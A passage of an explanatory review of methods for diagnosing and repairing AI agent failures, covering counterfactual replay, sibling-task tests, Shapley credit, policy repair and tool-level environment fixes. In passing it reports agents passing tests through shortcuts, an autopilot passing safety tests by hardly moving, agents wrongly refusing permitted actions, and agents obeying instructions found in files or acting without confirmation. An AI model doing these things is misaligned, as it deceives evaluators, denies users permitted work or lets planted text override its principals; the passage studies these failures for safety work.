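This kind of mistake leaves an unnecessary change in the list. The opposite mistake, dropping a necessary change, can happen when the system sometimes fails with only one cause present. In the earlier example, 50% of runs failed with both causes and 6% with the poor environment alone, so a single crash is weak evidence that a removed change was unnecessary. If the tester makes 12 runs and requires at least three crashes before dropping a change, each kind of mistake has a probability below 4%.

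### Testing explanations of agent failures

Developers often explain an AI agent's failure by having a person or another model read the transcript and name the decisive step. This method can look more reliable than it is on existing test sets, where always naming the last step matches 67% to 96% of the labels, according to a finding cited in *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026). *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, in which the same agent continues from the same restored state with only the supposed cause changed in its history.

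Canale and Soulis do something similar with actions. They restore a simulated back office to its state before a chosen step, replace one action, and let the same agent continue five times. As a placebo, they also replay the original action and let the agent continue five times. The difference between the two success rates is the effect of the replacement.

The placebo matters because an agent may do better on a second try even without a repair. Canale and Soulis kept only failures in which at most one of five placebo runs succeeded. With only five runs, a failure from which the agent would recover half the time still meets this condition 19% of the time. On the 62 failures they kept, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points more than the placebo did. They point out that an effective repair need not be at the original cause.

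The same design would work for testing the environment. The tester would restore the state, change one permission or file instead of the action, and compare the result with a rerun that changes nothing. The less faithful the restored state is, the less reliable the comparison. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats deciding which restored states are faithful enough as a step to complete before attributing failures to causes.

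Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, test explanations on new tasks instead of replaying the old one. Their method first builds an executable test, consisting of an environment, an instruction, a program that checks the outcome, and a reference solution. Each test has to pass three checks:

- The reference solution succeeds, and doing nothing fails.
- The code of the checking program contains no inaccessible or external conditions.
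- A separate AI reviewer finds no shortcuts, missing requirements or leaked answers.

The first check proves that an agent could complete the task, though not necessarily safely, and passing it doesn't make a test valid. In 1,451 rounds of test building, 349 candidates failed this check, and the reviewer rejected another 638 that had passed it. The most common fault, found in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work. In 255 rounds, the checking program imposed a requirement that the instruction never mentioned, so an agent could fail after doing everything it was asked.

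When an agent fails a validated test, a language model proposes an explanation, including the condition that triggered the error. ProbeAgent then builds "sibling" tasks that keep this condition but change the subject, data or file format. For example, if an agent analyses a spreadsheet but never saves the report, a sibling might ask for a saved report from a database. When there are at least three siblings, the verdict is "agent behaviour" if the error recurs in two thirds or more of them, "task-specific" if it recurs in none, and "weak" otherwise.

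Huang and colleagues ran ProbeAgent on 22 combinations of model and agent software and collected 1,244 failures. The searches tested 119 explanations on siblings. Only 20 of these explanations met the standard for agent behaviour, while 26 were weak and 25 had too few siblings for a verdict. For the other 48, the error never recurred. A plausible explanation of one transcript is therefore a poor predictor of what the agent will do next.

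These verdicts also leave out compound failures. Every sibling contains the suspected trigger, so an error's recurrence does not show that the trigger was necessary. Suppose an agent forgets to save its work in 30% of runs, whatever the task. ProbeAgent counts an error as recurring if it appears in any attempt at a task. With three siblings and three attempts at each, this error would get the "agent behaviour" verdict about 73% of the time. A second set of siblings without the trigger would show whether the environment contributed. The tester would also have to choose tests in which failing means causing harm, because most of ProbeAgent's failures are unfinished or incorrect work.

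### Repairing the agent or the environment

Removing either cause stops a compound failure. In the earlier example, 1% of runs fail at baseline, 4% with unsafe behaviour alone, 6% with the poor environment alone and 50% with both. Correcting the behaviour lowers the failure rate from 50% to 6%, a drop of 44 points, and correcting the environment instead lowers it to 4%, a drop of 46. These drops add up to 90 points, although the failure rate with both causes present is only 49 points above the baseline.

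*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes the same double counting when an agent's failure needs two wrong steps, and divides the credit with Shapley values. A Shapley value averages a cause's effect over every order in which the causes could be added. In a synthetic test, the two steps got 0.44 and 0.45, a sum of 0.89, close to the true total of 0.91. Applied here, the method gives the unsafe behaviour (3 + 44)/2 = 23.5 points and the environment (5 + 46)/2 = 25.5, which add up to 49. But these shares are a poor estimate of what a repair would gain, because a team that corrects only the behaviour gains 44 points, not 23.5.

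RADIUM repairs the agent by alternating between finding conditions that make the current control policy fail and finding similar policies that cope with them. It has to search for failures again after each change because a new policy can pass the tests that the old one failed and still have other weaknesses.

Dawson and colleagues tried this on a small camera-guided car that had to overtake two others. In 1,000 simulated trials, the failure rate fell from 4.4% to 0.6%. On the real car, it fell from 25% (5 of 20 trials) to 5% (1 of 20), a difference that could be due to chance. The repaired policy was less aggressive and avoided the risky overtaking manoeuvre. Such a change should prevent other crashes too, but it may reduce performance. Li and colleagues note that an autopilot can pass many safety tests by hardly moving.

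In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) repaired the environment without changing the agent. They studied 142 failed tasks involving airline bookings, shop orders, files, customer records and medical records, then changed the tools. For instance, a tool that returns one page of patient records now also gives the total number of records, and a booking tool rejects changes that the airline's rules forbid.

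Success rates rose by an average of 6.7 to 12.5 percentage points, depending on the type of work. The gain was 11.8 points on the tasks that Song and colleagues had analysed and 7.0 points on tasks they had not. The changes also raised the success rate of a smaller model, already specially trained for such work, by 8.8 points on the unanalysed tasks. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may gain less.

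Most of these failures are wrong or missing work rather than harm. The rule checks are the closest thing to a safety barrier, but the analysed tasks with GPT-4.1 had four rule-related failures both before and after the changes, although this count includes cases in which the agent wrongly refused a permitted action. Some fixes also exposed new failures. In the medical tasks, failures to find records fell from ten to none, but four tasks then ran out of their allowance because the agents were reading more records.

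The two sets of results cannot be compared numerically, but they suggest how widely each repair applies. A repaired agent behaves better in every environment, including ones that nobody tested, but the improvement is rarely complete. If training prevents the unsafe behaviour in nine runs out of ten, the example's failure rate falls to 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 50 = 10.4%, not 6%. A new version of the model may also lose the improvement.

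Repairing an environment protects only that environment, but it can block unsafe acts that the search never found. If an agent cannot write to the live database, none of its commands can damage the data there, whatever led the agent to run them. The repair also protects against any other agent that uses the same tools. These benefits come only from limits that software enforces.

Song and colleagues advise developers to fix the environment first, because changing tools takes less work than retraining a model. For language-model agents, that seems right whenever one enforced limit can block the harm, because a search finds only some of the behaviours that could cause it. When nobody can control the environment, as with fog, developers can either repair the agent or keep it out of those conditions. An agent that will work in many environments also needs its behaviour repaired, because otherwise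 someone would have to find and fix the same fault in each environment.

The list of failures from a search can help the team choose what to repair. Suppose that acting without confirmation does harm in three environments, the first with access to live data, the second with no spending limit and the third with a public upload folder. Obeying instructions found in a file does harm in the first and third. Correcting the two behaviours covers all five failures, while covering them by correcting the environments takes three repairs. If the team can make only one repair, teaching the agent to ask for confirmation covers three failures, and no single environment repair covers more than two. These counts include only the failures the search found, and both RADIUM and Aegis show that repairs change which failures remain, so the team has to search again after each repair.
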